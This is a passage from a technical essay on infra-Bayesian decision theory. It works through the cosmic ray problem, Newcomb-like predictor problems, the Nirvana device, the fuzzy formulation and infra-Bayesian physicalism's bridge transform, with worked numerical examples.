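Two earlier decision theories also make agents defy forecasts, but only when an action seems impossible or nearly so. In modal decision theory, an agent searches for proofs that an action implies an outcome, starting with the best outcome. If it could prove that it will not take some action, that action would imply every outcome, including the best one, so the agent would take it. Appel regards this as a special case of the infra-Bayesian treatment of contradictions. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers agents that get their probabilities for logical statements from a market of traders. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and a rich trader bets that taking the $10 would be worth nothing. The agent then takes the $5, so the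 bet is void and the trader never loses money. One fix is for the agent to take any action whose probability falls below a small threshold. But a rare bad action could be disastrous, and an action taken for exploration may have different effects from the same action taken deliberately, for example if someone else can predict only deliberate choices. An infra-Bayesian agent that assigns no probabilities to its own actions does not need to take each one occasionally to define what it would lead to.

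### Forecasts that still affect the choice

A distribution that makes a policy unlikely can still determine the policy's worst-case value, even when the set includes another distribution that makes the policy likely. Suppose one distribution gives policy π a probability of 1 and an expected utility of 0.8. A second gives π a probability of 0.3 and an expected utility of 0.1 if the agent follows it. After the update, the value of π is 0.8 under the first distribution and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73 under the second, so its worst-case value is 0.73. The second distribution would no longer determine the worst case if it gave π a probability below 2/9.

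The number 0.73 is also hard to interpret as a guarantee. If the second distribution is right about the consequences of π, an agent that follows π can expect only 0.1. The other 0.63 comes from treating the remaining cases as contradictions, which give the agent no actual payoff. The guarantee of 0.73 holds only if the agent actually receives a payoff of 1 whenever it departs from the forecast.

If all bounded payoffs are allowed, g is infinite, and only the first distribution remains after the update, because only it assigns probability 1 to π. The policy is then worth 0.8. But if no distribution assigns probability 1 to a policy, that policy has infinite value. The third encoding of the cosmic ray problem, which worked well with g = 1, therefore fails. A ray may reverse either choice, so no distribution assigns probability 1 to either action. Both actions have infinite value, and the agent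 has no reason to prefer one to the other.

With g = 1, a prior over several hypotheses limits the incentive to defy a forecast. Suppose the agent will not follow π under a hypothesis with weight 0.1, while a hypothesis with weight 0.9 includes a distribution in which the agent certainly follows π and earns 0. The mixture contains a distribution that gives π a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 0. After the update, π is worth 0.1, so the agent will prefer any policy worth more than that. The infinite version has no such limit, because a single hypothesis that rules out π, however small its weight, makes π infinitely valuable.

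If a hypothesis wrongly implies that the agent has no choice, it also loses influence quickly once the agent acts against its forecast. For example, an agent might give the first encoding a weight of 0.1 and the third a weight of 0.9. Going left is then worth 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.1 × 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.5005 ≈ 0.55. The agent goes right, and the counterpart of Bayes' theorem reduces the weight of the first encoding from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

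### Whether the problem is dissolved

Appel considers the cosmic ray problem dissolved, which seems right for one part of it. The evidential agent avoids going right because its expectation that it won't go right is enough on its own to make that action look bad. With g = 1, a low probability of going right makes the action look better, so this expectation can no longer deter the agent from going right.

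But the three encodings lead to different choices, and the theory does not determine which is correct. The second and third differ on whether going right causes the rays or the rays strike independently. Causal decision theory needs the same information as an input, in the form of a graph of what causes what. Functional decision theory, which also takes into account what follows logically from the agent's way of deciding, needs a graph of logical dependence as well. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, how to construct this graph is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. An infra-Bayesian agent can express either answer about the rays as a set of distributions, but it still needs a way to find out which is true.

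The encoding also has to specify what counts as the agent's action. In the third encoding, the agent updates on the direction it actually goes, which a ray may have reversed. This barely matters when the chance of a ray is 0.001. If the chance were 0.4, the agent would value both directions at 0.6 and be indifferent, although intending to go right has an expected utility of 0.3 and intending to go left only 0.24. If the outcomes recorded the agent's intention and the agent updated on that instead, it would calculate exactly these expected utilities.

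An agent that is unsure about the encoding can put a prior over the possibilities. If it considers only the second and third encodings, it will go right as long as the second has a weight below about 0.2. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses a similar refusal in Troll Bridge, a puzzle about agents that reason themselves out of ever crossing a bridge. It suggests that refusing to cross is reasonable if the agent does so because it gives the danger a high enough probability, but insane if the agent would refuse whatever its starting beliefs. By this standard, it is reasonable for an agent that gives the second encoding a weight of 0.5 to go left.

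However, such an agent may never discover that it was wrong. Both encodings predict that it will almost certainly see no ray if it goes left, so going left again provides almost no evidence about what going right would do. A Bayesian agent that expects an untried action to be harmful has the same problem.

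## How observations may depend on the agent's policy

In the cosmic ray problem, the rays depend at most on the agent's actions. In other decision problems, the agent's observations also depend on what it would have done in situations that may never arise, usually because someone has predicted its policy. Appel sorts belief functions into three classes by how much of this dependence they allow.

### Problems with a predictor

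Each of these problems involves Omega, who predicts the agent's policy and is never wrong.

In Newcomb's problem, box A holds $1,000 and box B is closed. Omega put $1 million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent takes either box B alone or both boxes.

In the transparent version, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses. Omega fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. A policy now has to cover both cases, and each of the four policies leads to one history:

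| If box B is empty, take | If box B is full, take | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | Box B is full, and the agent gets $1 million |
| Both | B | Box B is full, and the agent gets $1 million |
| B | Both | Box B is empty, and the agent gets $0 |
| Both | Both | Box B is empty, and the agent gets $1,000 |

In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

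### Three classes of belief function

As before, Θ(π) is the belief about histories under policy π. Suppose Omega expects the agent to follow π, but the agent in fact follows π′. Nothing changes as long as the agent acts as expected. If it reaches a point where it acts differently, it contradicts the prediction, and a contradiction has the greatest possible value. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the value of being mispredicted in this way is

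Θ(π|π′)(U) = Θ(π)( U on histories that π′ can produce, 1 on all others )

This is the raw update of Θ(π) on the event that π′ could have produced the history, using an off-event utility of 1.

An acausal belief function is any belief function at all, so what the agent observes may depend on its policy in any way. A pseudocausal one must satisfy

Θ(π|π′)(U) ≥ Θ(π′)(U) for all π, π′ and U

An agent that follows π′ then never does worse by being mispredicted than by being predicted correctly. A causal belief function must satisfy

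Θ(π′) = (π′·)∗( ⋀_π (π·)*( Θ(π) ) )

Here (π·) maps a deterministic environment to the single history that π produces in it. The formula pulls each Θ(π) back to a belief about environments, intersects these beliefs over all policies, and applies π′ to the result. If this gives Θ(π′) for every π′, then a single belief about environments accounts for what happens under every policy.

| Class | What a state records | How the policy affects observations |
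|---|---|---|
| Acausal | A policy and a history it can produce | In any way |
| Pseudocausal | A history, treated as a destiny | Actions rule out destinies |
| Causal | A deterministic environment | The environment responds to actions |

Every causal belief function is also pseudocausal. The three problems above fall into different classes. Newcomb's problem is causal in this technical sense because the class depends only on the pattern of observations, not on the mechanism behind it. The agent sees the money only after it has acted, so its observations are the same as in an ordinary environment that pays $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two.

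Counterfactual mugging is not causal. A policy that pays Omega after heads and a policy that refuses take the same actions after tails, so any deterministic environment in which the coin lands tails gives both the same history. But after tails, Omega pays $10,000 to the first and nothing to the second.

Whether counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal depends on the range of payoffs. If all bounded payoffs are allowed, a contradiction has infinite value. For credal sets, the pseudocausal condition then requires that any distribution possible under a policy π also be possible under every policy π′ that differs from π only in situations to which that distribution gives probability 0. Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition because the coin lands heads half the time whatever the policy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it satisfies only a weaker condition.

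Transparent Newcomb fails even the version with infinite value. An agent that always takes both boxes is certain to find box B empty. A second policy is to take both boxes if box B is empty and only box B if it is full. The two policies differ only when box B is full, which has probability 0 under the first policy but is certain under the second.

### What the square theorems establish

The four forms of hypothesis (first-person or third-person, static or dynamic) are the corners of a square whose sides are translations between them. The square commutes if every route between two corners gives the same result. Appel's Theorem 2 establishes this for all belief functions when the states are policies paired with histories. Theorem 3 establishes it for pseudocausal belief functions when the states are destinies, and Theorem 5 for causal ones when the states are deterministic environments. By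 the same theorems, the square also commutes for any belief about the states that is unchanged by translation into a belief function and back. Each kind of state therefore contains exactly the information needed to represent its class of belief functions.

Transparent Newcomb shows why acausal problems need the policy in the state. The third-person belief D leaves the policy open. It contains the four rows of the earlier table, each labelled with its policy, and all their mixtures. To find what happens under "both if empty, B if full", the agent updates D on having that policy. That policy's row then gives the utility of $1 million and the other rows give 1, so the worst case is the utility of $1 million, which is correct.

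Pseudocausal problems don't need the label, because the actions in the histories are enough to identify the policy. In counterfactual mugging, D contains two distributions and their mixtures. The first is an even chance of "heads, pays $100" and "tails, gets $10,000", and the second is an even chance of "heads, refuses" and "tails, gets nothing". The agent updates on the history being one that a paying policy could produce. If contradictions have infinite value, this update discards every distribution that gives "heads, refuses" a positive probability, and only the first remains.

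In Newcomb's problem, under the belief about taking one box, that action yields $1 million, and under the belief about taking both, that action yields $1,000. Intersecting the two beliefs leaves a single environment with both payoffs, and letting either policy act in it recovers the original belief about that policy.

When the states are environments, different beliefs can give the same observations under every policy. Suppose an observation is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent does. An even mixture of the environments "always 0" and "always 1" describes this, and so does an even mixture of "copy the action" and "reverse the action". Theorem 5 uses the largest belief that gives the right observations, for the same reason that Kosoy and Appel represent an inframeasure by its largest set.

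### Which step-by-step models give which class

Theorems 4 and 6 concern arbitrary states. They apply to any first-person dynamic hypothesis whose steps satisfy the regularity conditions for unrolling indefinitely. By Theorem 4, unrolling such a hypothesis gives a pseudocausal belief function, though it may need rescaling. By Theorem 6, the result is causal if every step also returns a credal set.

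*Proofs Theorems 6-8, Propositions 2, 3* proves Theorem 6 by combining the worst-case choices from each step. If every step returns a credal set, these choices consist of one distribution over the next observation for each possible history and action. Together they form an ordinary probabilistic environment that covers every action, and the same choices are available whatever the agent's policy. Any probabilistic environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the whole hypothesis is a belief about deterministic environments. The argument fails if a step may return bottom, because then some actions have no next observation.

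Theorem 2 gives every acausal belief function a dynamic form, but the agent must update the starting state on its own policy before unrolling that form. Without this update, the policy has an effect only through the actions it produces, which is not enough for transparent Newcomb. Because Theorem 2 relies on the update, it does not conflict with Theorem 4.

Appel has also described intermediate classes, from preliminary and unpublished work. In a semicausal belief function, learning more about what the policy does later gives no further information about what happens now. This class lies between pseudocausal and causal, and seems to match dynamic hypotheses whose steps need not be crisp. The supercausal class is stricter than causal, and seems to lie between models with hidden states and models whose state is fully observed. A class can lie between these two kinds of model because hidden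 states can add observable behaviour that no credal-set rule based on the record reproduces, as the biased coin showed.

### The Nirvana device

Kosoy and Appel had a way to handle predictors before they had these theorems. In 2020, they asked how a set of ordinary environments, each of which responds only to actions, could represent Omega, a predictor that responds to policies.

For each policy, the infra-Bayesian representation includes an environment in which Omega has already predicted that policy. Newcomb's problem then has two environments, one with box B full and one with it empty, and the agent assigns them no probabilities. With only these environments, the agent wrongly takes both boxes, because the worst case is $1,000 for taking both and $0 for taking one. The error arises because the worst case for taking one box is an environment in which Omega's prediction is wrong.

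They therefore add a rule that if the agent's action ever differs from the prediction, it enters Nirvana, an imaginary state of infinite reward:

| Agent takes | Omega predicted B only | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $1 million | Nirvana | $1 million |
| Both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction is now never the worst case, so the agent compares only the two cases in which Omega is right, and takes box B.

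The device depends on worst-case reasoning. Shah's alternative uses best-case reasoning and instead gives mispredictions a value of minus infinity, so the best case always has a correct prediction. Appel warned against combining minus infinity with worst-case reasoning, because every policy would then look equally bad.

Infinite reward also requires deterministic policies. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take one box or both. Whatever Omega predicted, the agent contradicts it half the time, so the expected reward is infinite in both environments. The agent would therefore prefer the coin toss to any definite choice, even though the infinite reward is not a real payoff. Kosoy and Appel also had other reasons for restricting policies this way and treating random number generators as part of the environment.

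*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020) defines Nirvana as a special observation that may occur at any time and ends the history. The post also considers giving Nirvana a reward of 1 at every later step instead, which it describes as mathematically cleaner. This version cannot rule out every misprediction, because the agent's gain from exposing a misprediction has to exceed its loss from being mispredicted. That can fail if the situation that would expose the error is very unlikely or far in the future. For example, if the agent discounts rewards by 0.99 per step, a Nirvana that begins after 500 steps is worth less than 1% of one that begins immediately.

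Giving Nirvana infinite reward complicated the mathematics. A signed measure with a negative part on Nirvana would have a value of minus infinity, so the 2020 post had to exclude such measures. Appel later traced much of the difficulty to combining infinite utility with the rules for payoffs between 0 and 1. Understanding bottom made it unnecessary to add Nirvana explicitly. When the states are destinies, an action that contradicts the destiny leads to bottom, which already has the greatest possible value.

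Theorem 7 turns bottom back into a state. Take a pseudocausal hypothesis with destinies as states, and add one more state, N, for Nirvana:

- If the action matches the destiny, the next observation is either the one in the destiny or Nirvana, with no probabilities assigned to the two.
- If the action differs from the destiny, the next state is N.
- From N, every action leads back to N.

Every step now returns a credal set, so by Theorem 6 the new belief function Θ_N is causal. Let U_N be 1 on any history that reaches Nirvana and equal to U on the rest. The theorem says that the agent values every policy as it did before:

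Θ_N(π′)(U_N) = min over π of Θ(π|π′)(U) = Θ(π′)(U)

The first equality holds because, in the worst case, following π′ against a given destiny leads to that destiny if π′ can produce it and to Nirvana otherwise. The second holds because pseudocausality ensures that no term in the minimum is below Θ(π′)(U), and the term with π = π′ equals Θ(π′)(U). An agent that can only represent environments that respond to actions can therefore handle any pseudocausal problem, as long as it highly values Nirvana, an imaginary state.

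A gap remains between this result and learning theory. U_N is 1 no matter how late the history reaches Nirvana, but an agent that discounts future rewards would value a late Nirvana less. Appel left open how well the results carry over to discounting agents.

### The fuzzy formulation

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats the same problems without Nirvana or infinite values. It describes a problem with a function that takes a policy and the observations so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. It then builds a step-by-step model that an agent can face repeatedly. Each state records the policy that Omega predicted and the observations so far in the current episode.

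At the start of an episode, the agent is totally uncertain about which policy was predicted. If its action agrees with the prediction, the next observation has the probabilities that the problem specifies. If its action contradicts the prediction, the model returns bottom, which removes that branch's probability from the total. The missing probability contributes no loss, so a contradiction never increases a policy's expected loss. When the episode ends, the agent is again totally uncertain about the prediction.

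In XOR blackmail, the probability of an observation depends on the agent's policy. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and who can predict whether the owner will pay, considers sending a letter. The letter says that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends it only if it is true. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and an owner who would refuse gets it only when there are.

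The post scales losses so that $1 million of damage counts as 1 and a $1,000 payment as 0.001. In counterfactual mugging, the loss is 1 for losing $100, about 0.99 for getting nothing, and 0 for getting $10,000.

| Problem | Policy | Expected loss if predicted to pay | Expected loss if predicted to refuse | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
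| XOR blackmail | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mugging | Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Mugging | Refuse | 0 | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

Suppose the blackmailer expects the owner to refuse, but the owner would in fact pay. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, so there is no loss. With probability 0.01 there are termites and a letter, and the owner contradicts the prediction by paying. That 0.01 of probability is dropped, which leaves an expected loss of 0. The highest expected loss therefore comes from a correct prediction, so the agent refuses to pay the blackmailer but pays in the mugging.

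These are the policies with the lowest expected loss when predictions are correct, and neither of the two standard decision theories finds all of them:

| Problem | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes box B | Takes box B |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

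The post describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, which gives the best recommendation in all the post's examples. According to the post, the advantage of the infra-Bayesian version is that an agent learning from its environment can run it as code.

### Predictions that nothing can expose

The agent does less well in transparent Newcomb. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introductory post that works through the Nirvana device, explains why. With the sums used here, the payoffs are:

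| Policy: if empty, if full | Omega expects "B if full" | Omega expects "B if empty, both if full" | Omega expects "both" in either case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | $1 million | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| Both, B | $1 million | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B, both | Nirvana | $0 | Nirvana | $0 |
| Both, both | Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The second and fourth policies tie for the best worst case, but when Omega predicts correctly, the second earns $1 million and the fourth only $1,000. If Omega wrongly predicts that an agent following the second policy would take both boxes when both are full, it leaves box B empty. The agent then never sees a full box B, so it can never show that the prediction was wrong.

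The difficulty disappears if Omega's rule is instead to leave box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. If Omega wrongly makes this prediction about an agent that would take only box B, the agent sees the empty box and refutes the prediction by taking only that box. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* calculates that the agent now finds the best policy, which is to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. The agent then finds box B full and receives $1,001,000.

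Theorem 8 describes in general what happens when an agent treats an acausal problem as pseudocausal. The translation removes the policy from the state, so that only destinies remain. As a belief function, the result is

Θ_p(π′)(U) = min over π of Θ(π|π′)(U)

The agent follows π′, but Omega may have expected any policy. Θ_p is always pseudocausal, but the translation can lower the value guaranteed for π′. This happens whenever some misprediction would hurt the agent more than the chance of exposing it would help. In transparent Newcomb, the guarantee for the policy "take both boxes if box B is empty, and only box B if it is full" falls from $1 million to $1,000.

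In Appel's example of a harmful misprediction, an agent dies and comes before the Egyptian god Anubis. If Anubis judges in its favour, the agent goes to the afterlife. Otherwise, a monster devours it. The judgement depends entirely on what the agent would do in some very unlikely situation in the afterlife.

Suppose that Anubis admits every agent it expects to behave well, and that the situation then arises with probability 0.1. If Anubis expects an agent to behave badly, it admits the agent with probability 0.1, so the situation arises with probability 0.01. The afterlife is worth 0.8 and being devoured is worth 0. A well-behaved agent gets 0.8 if Anubis predicts its behavior correctly. If Anubis predicts wrongly, the agent gets 1 with probability 0.01 (the situation arises and it can prove Anubis wrong), 0.8 with probability 0.09 (it is admitted but the situation never arises), and 0 otherwise.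 The translation therefore reduces the agent's guaranteed expected value from 0.8 to 0.082.

There are two ways to prevent such a loss. Either predictions about unlikely situations have only small effects, or the agent's ordinary payoffs are small compared with the value of a contradiction. Appel combines them in a condition called x-pseudocausality, where x is a number above 0 and at most 1:

Θ(π|π′)(U) ≥ Θ(π′)( min(U, x) ) for all π, π′ and U

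With x = 1, this is ordinary pseudocausality. For credal sets, Proposition 2 shows that it is equivalent to a condition on probabilities. For every π and π′, and every distribution μ in Θ(π),

μ(histories that π′ cannot produce) ≥ x · (distance from μ to Θ(π′))

The left-hand side is the chance that an agent following π′ exposes the misprediction. The right-hand side uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it measures how much the misprediction changes what happens. A prediction may therefore have large effects only if the agent has a good chance of refuting it.

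One direction of the proof takes a few lines. Let ν be the distribution in Θ(π′) closest to μ, let d be the distance between them, and let m be the part that they share. Whatever ν has beyond m totals d. If U is never above x, then

value when mispredicted ≥ m(U) + μ(histories that π′ cannot produce) ≥ m(U) + x·d ≥ ν(U)

The last expression is at least Θ(π′)(U), so the misprediction does not lower the agent's guarantee. Proposition 3 gives the same result. If a problem is x-pseudocausal and utilities lie between 0 and x, the translation leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

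The largest x differs between the problems. In counterfactual mugging, a misprediction changes the entire history, so the distance is 1, and the agent exposes the misprediction whenever the coin lands heads. The largest x is therefore 1/2. With the numbers for Anubis, the chance of exposure is 0.01 and the distance is 0.91, so x can be at most about 0.011. If the agent scaled its utilities down to that range, it would no longer have to worry about misprediction. In transparent Newcomb, the chance of exposure is 0 and the distance is 1, so no positive x works and rescaling does not help.

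However, scaling utilities down makes a contradiction worth more compared with ordinary payoffs, which strengthens the agent's incentive to defy forecasts of its own behaviour.

### Noise and repetition

Transparent Newcomb becomes tractable if Omega sometimes errs. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* gives Omega a small chance of filling or emptying box B by mistake. Box B can then be full or empty whatever Omega predicted, so every wrong prediction carries some chance of Nirvana. Since Nirvana's reward is infinite, any chance of it makes the expected reward infinite, so the worst case for each policy is a correct prediction. If the chance of error is 0.01, taking both boxes when B is empty and only B when it is full has an expected reward of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both boxes.

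Kosoy and Appel's 2020 post gives a second remedy that keeps Omega a perfect predictor. It extends measures so that they can mark a Nirvana outcome as having a positive probability smaller than any ordinary positive number. The agent still counts such an outcome as infinitely valuable, which rules out even mispredictions that it has no ordinary chance of exposing.

Noise alone is not enough when contradictions have a finite value. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* considers an Omega who also fills box B with probability ε when it expects the agent to take both boxes if both are full. In a single episode, an agent that would take only box B when it is full exposes a misprediction with probability ε. The largest x is only ε, and the agent's policy still ties with always taking both boxes.

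If the game is repeated, however, every episode in which Omega mispredicts gives the agent another chance to expose the error, and one contradiction removes the loss from the whole sequence. The probability that the agent has exposed none of k mispredictions is (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 0.01 and there are 1,000 episodes, in the worst case Omega mispredicts about 100 times and the agent's average loss is about 0.04, compared with about 0.99 for an agent that always takes both boxes. As the number of episodes grows, the first agent's average loss approaches that of getting $1 million every time.

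The post's main theorem generalizes this. It assumes its own version of pseudocausality, which requires an optimal policy π* such that any other policy is also optimal if π* could have produced every history possible under that policy. Under this condition, as the agent's discount factor approaches 1, the lowest loss it can guarantee in the fuzzy model approaches the lowest loss in the actual problem, and policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem. Of the problems the post discusses, only transparent Newcomb with a perfect Omega violates the condition.

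### Whether these are the right answers

A reader of the 2020 posts thought the failure on transparent Newcomb pointed to a deeper problem, which was that the theory selects actions that do well across a distribution of outcomes when it should be based on what logically causes a decision procedure to succeed. He also found the repairs somewhat hacky. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian hypotheses do reflect the structure of these problems, so an agent that has them should need far less experience than one that treats the environment as a black box and proceeds by trial and error. But she agreed that the objection was partly right, because an agent's beliefs must take a form that it can learn, and cannot simply be a given system of logical relationships.

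Another defence is that some problems are unfair. Someone can always invent a predictor that pays everyone except those who use a particular decision procedure, and failing such a test is little evidence against the procedure. *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* takes this view and treats pseudocausality as the theory's criterion of fairness, which requires that what happens to an agent not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability 0.

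The argument from learning seems stronger to me than the argument from fairness alone, but the evidence available to the agent, rather than taste, decides the question.

In transparent Newcomb, an agent that always takes both boxes sees an empty box B in every episode. It would see the same thing if box B were always empty whatever the agent's policy, so experience would not teach it to change its policy. Still, the problem does not seem designed to punish one procedure, since it rewards any agent that would leave box A behind. Someone who is told the rules and believes them can work out the right policy without any experience. The theory can represent such a person's beliefs in an acausal form, but it has no general guarantee that an agent could learn them.

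Another objection is that Nirvana amounts to evidential reasoning. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* argued that in Newcomb's problem the procedure matches that of an evidential agent who gives no credence to worlds in which Omega is wrong. The post's author agreed about Newcomb's problem but gave counterfactual mugging as a case where the two agents differ. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential agent refuses to pay $100 because it compares losing $100 with losing nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it still counts what its policy earns on tails.

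This reply shows that the two theories differ, but the difference in counterfactual mugging comes from judging whole policies in advance and keeping to them after an observation, not from Nirvana. An evidential agent that chose its whole policy before the coin toss, and could bind itself to that policy, would also pay. Nirvana instead lets the agent compare policies without assigning probabilities to which one it will follow, so it never has to condition on a choice it considers impossible.

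## Beliefs that do not presuppose an observer

The beliefs about histories described so far all presuppose an agent that acts and observes in turn. Even a third-person hypothesis, which describes a world that contains the agent, needs a way to determine the agent's actions and observations from the state of the world. Physics doesn't provide one. A theory of quantum fields doesn't mention the pixels of a camera, so an agent that sees through a camera needs extra rules, called bridge rules, to translate fields into pixels. Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to do without bridge rules in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

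Bridge rules are probably more complicated than the laws of physics, which weakens the usual case for preferring simple hypotheses. They also make some absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, the agent can describe the event briefly as "all pixels are black". The hypothesis that the constants of physics change when this happens is therefore barely more complicated than ordinary physics. A physicist would have to describe the camera in terms of particles to state the same hypothesis, and would find it extremely contrived. An agent that takes its own existence for granted also cannot count that existence as evidence for a theory that explains it, such as evolution.

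A physicalist agent starts from a description of the whole universe and looks for its own source code in it. In a second interview with Filan (2022), Kosoy explained that if the universe runs this code on certain inputs, the agent expects to see those inputs.

### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis covers both physics and mathematics. Let Φ be the set of possible states of the physical universe, where each state includes the universe's entire history. Φ can differ between hypotheses. Let Γ be the set of ways that computations could turn out. Each y in Γ assigns an output to every program on a finite list. Even programs that never halt are assigned an output, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

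The hypothesis Θ is a set of measures over pairs (y, x), with y in Γ and x in Φ. These measures can link y and x. For example, if a computer is running a program, the number on its screen is the program's output, even if the agent can't predict either.

The bridge transform takes Θ and returns a set of measures over triples (y, α, x). The new term α is a subset of Γ containing the assignments of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. A program with more than two possible outputs may also run partially if α excludes some of its outputs but leaves several.

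To decide whether a measure θ over triples belongs to the result, first check that it gives measure only to triples in which y is in α. Then take any function s from Γ to itself and do the following:

1. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leaving α and x as they are.
2. Delete the measure on triples in which s(y) is not in α.
3. Drop α, which leaves a measure over pairs.

θ belongs to the bridge transform if, for every choice of s, the final measure belongs to Θ. In other words, changing the outputs in any way that the physical facts leave open must never produce something that the hypothesis rules out. Kosoy's informal version is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

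### One program and one bit

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a single bit on a screen. The agent assigns no probabilities to the output. Three hypotheses about the screen give different answers about whether the program runs:

| Screen | Chance of bit 1 if the output is 0 | Chance of bit 1 if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program does not run |
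|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

If the screen shows the output, consider the triple (0, {0, 1}, 0), in which the output is 0, the physical facts leave both outputs open, and the bit is 0. This triple fails because changing the output to 1 leaves the bit at 0, a combination the hypothesis rules out. The triple (0, {0}, 0) passes because step 2 deletes it when the output changes. The same reasoning applies to an output of 1, so the program certainly runs. If the screen is off, (0, {0, 1}, 0) also passes because the bit is 0 for either output, so the program need not run.

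For the noisy screen, the following measure has an output of 0 throughout:

| Outputs left open | Bit | Measure | Measure after changing the output to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Deleted |

Before the change, the measure gives bit 0 a total of 0.8 and bit 1 a total of 0.2, as the hypothesis predicts for an output of 0. After the change, the totals are 0.3 and 0.2, which do not exceed the 0.3 and 0.7 predicted for an output of 1. The measure therefore passes, and it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the program not running.

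No measure can give a higher probability. The part that leaves both outputs open remains when one output is changed to the other, so the probability it gives each bit cannot exceed the smaller of the two predicted chances. Those smaller chances are 0.3 and 0.2, so the total is at most 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, for one program with two outputs, the highest probability that the program does not run is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two predictions.

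### Why the sets contain incomplete measures

Deleting measure in step 2 left a total of 0.5, so Θ must be allowed to contain measures that total less than 1. Kosoy and Appel therefore use homogenous ultracontributions, which are the same objects as Gelb's supracontributions. Reducing a measure in such a set always gives another measure in the set. The sets are called homogenous because doubling a loss doubles its highest expected value. In terms of utilities instead of losses, they are the cohomogenous beliefs.

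A credal set of probability distributions that each sum to 1 is often enough for ordinary histories, because a policy in an ordinary environment always produces some history. In the bridge transform, however, changing a computation's output can contradict the physical facts, so a measure can total less than 1. As in the fuzzy treatment of Newcomb's problem, the missing measure represents a contradiction and adds no loss.

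The transform also needs uncertainty without probabilities. If an agent is certain that a program outputs 0, changing the output to 1 always contradicts its hypothesis, so the program counts as running even if the screen is off. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, where the answer is always yes. If the hypothesis were a single probability distribution, nearly every program would count as running.

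Mixing hypotheses can also lose the information that a program runs. Suppose the screen shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite bit under another, so the program runs under both. An equal mixture of the two predicts each bit with probability 1/2 regardless of the output, so under the mixture the program need not run. The agent therefore transforms each hypothesis separately and drops its physical states, then combines the results using its prior.

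### Observations and policies

The agent's source code, G, is a program that takes a history and returns an action. "I see a red room" means that the universe runs G on a history that ends with a red room. A hypothesis predicts this if it implies that the physical world depends on whether G responds to the red room by raising its left hand or its right.

The agent's loss also depends only on what programs output (y) and which of them run (α). A selfish agent assigns losses to the histories on which the universe runs G. An agent that wants paperclips has to value computations that simulate a physics in which paperclips exist, and Kosoy accepts that it will value simulated paperclips as much as any others.

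To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps the members of its transformed prior whose measure lies entirely on C_π, the set of pairs (y, α) in which G follows π. It then finds the highest expected loss:

L(π) = max over θ in Br(prior), with all measure on C_π, of θ(L)

It chooses the policy for which this number is lowest. Suppose the program behind the noisy screen is the agent itself, and its output is its action. The loss is 0.4 if the agent runs and chooses 0, 0.2 if it runs and chooses 1, and 1 if it does not run. In the worst case it fails to run with probability 0.5, so the expected losses are

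choosing 0: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

choosing 1: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

and it chooses 1. Now suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the screen is off. Under that hypothesis the worst case is that the agent never exists, with a loss of 1 for either action. The totals become 0.85 and 0.8, and the choice stays the same. The agent doesn't have to rule out worlds without it, because they cancel in the comparison, like the unavoidable disasters earlier. Hypotheses that make its existence more likely have more influence on what it does, which is how its existence comes to count in favour of a theory. A hypothesis under which the universe runs G on everything, whatever G does, usually has little influence either.

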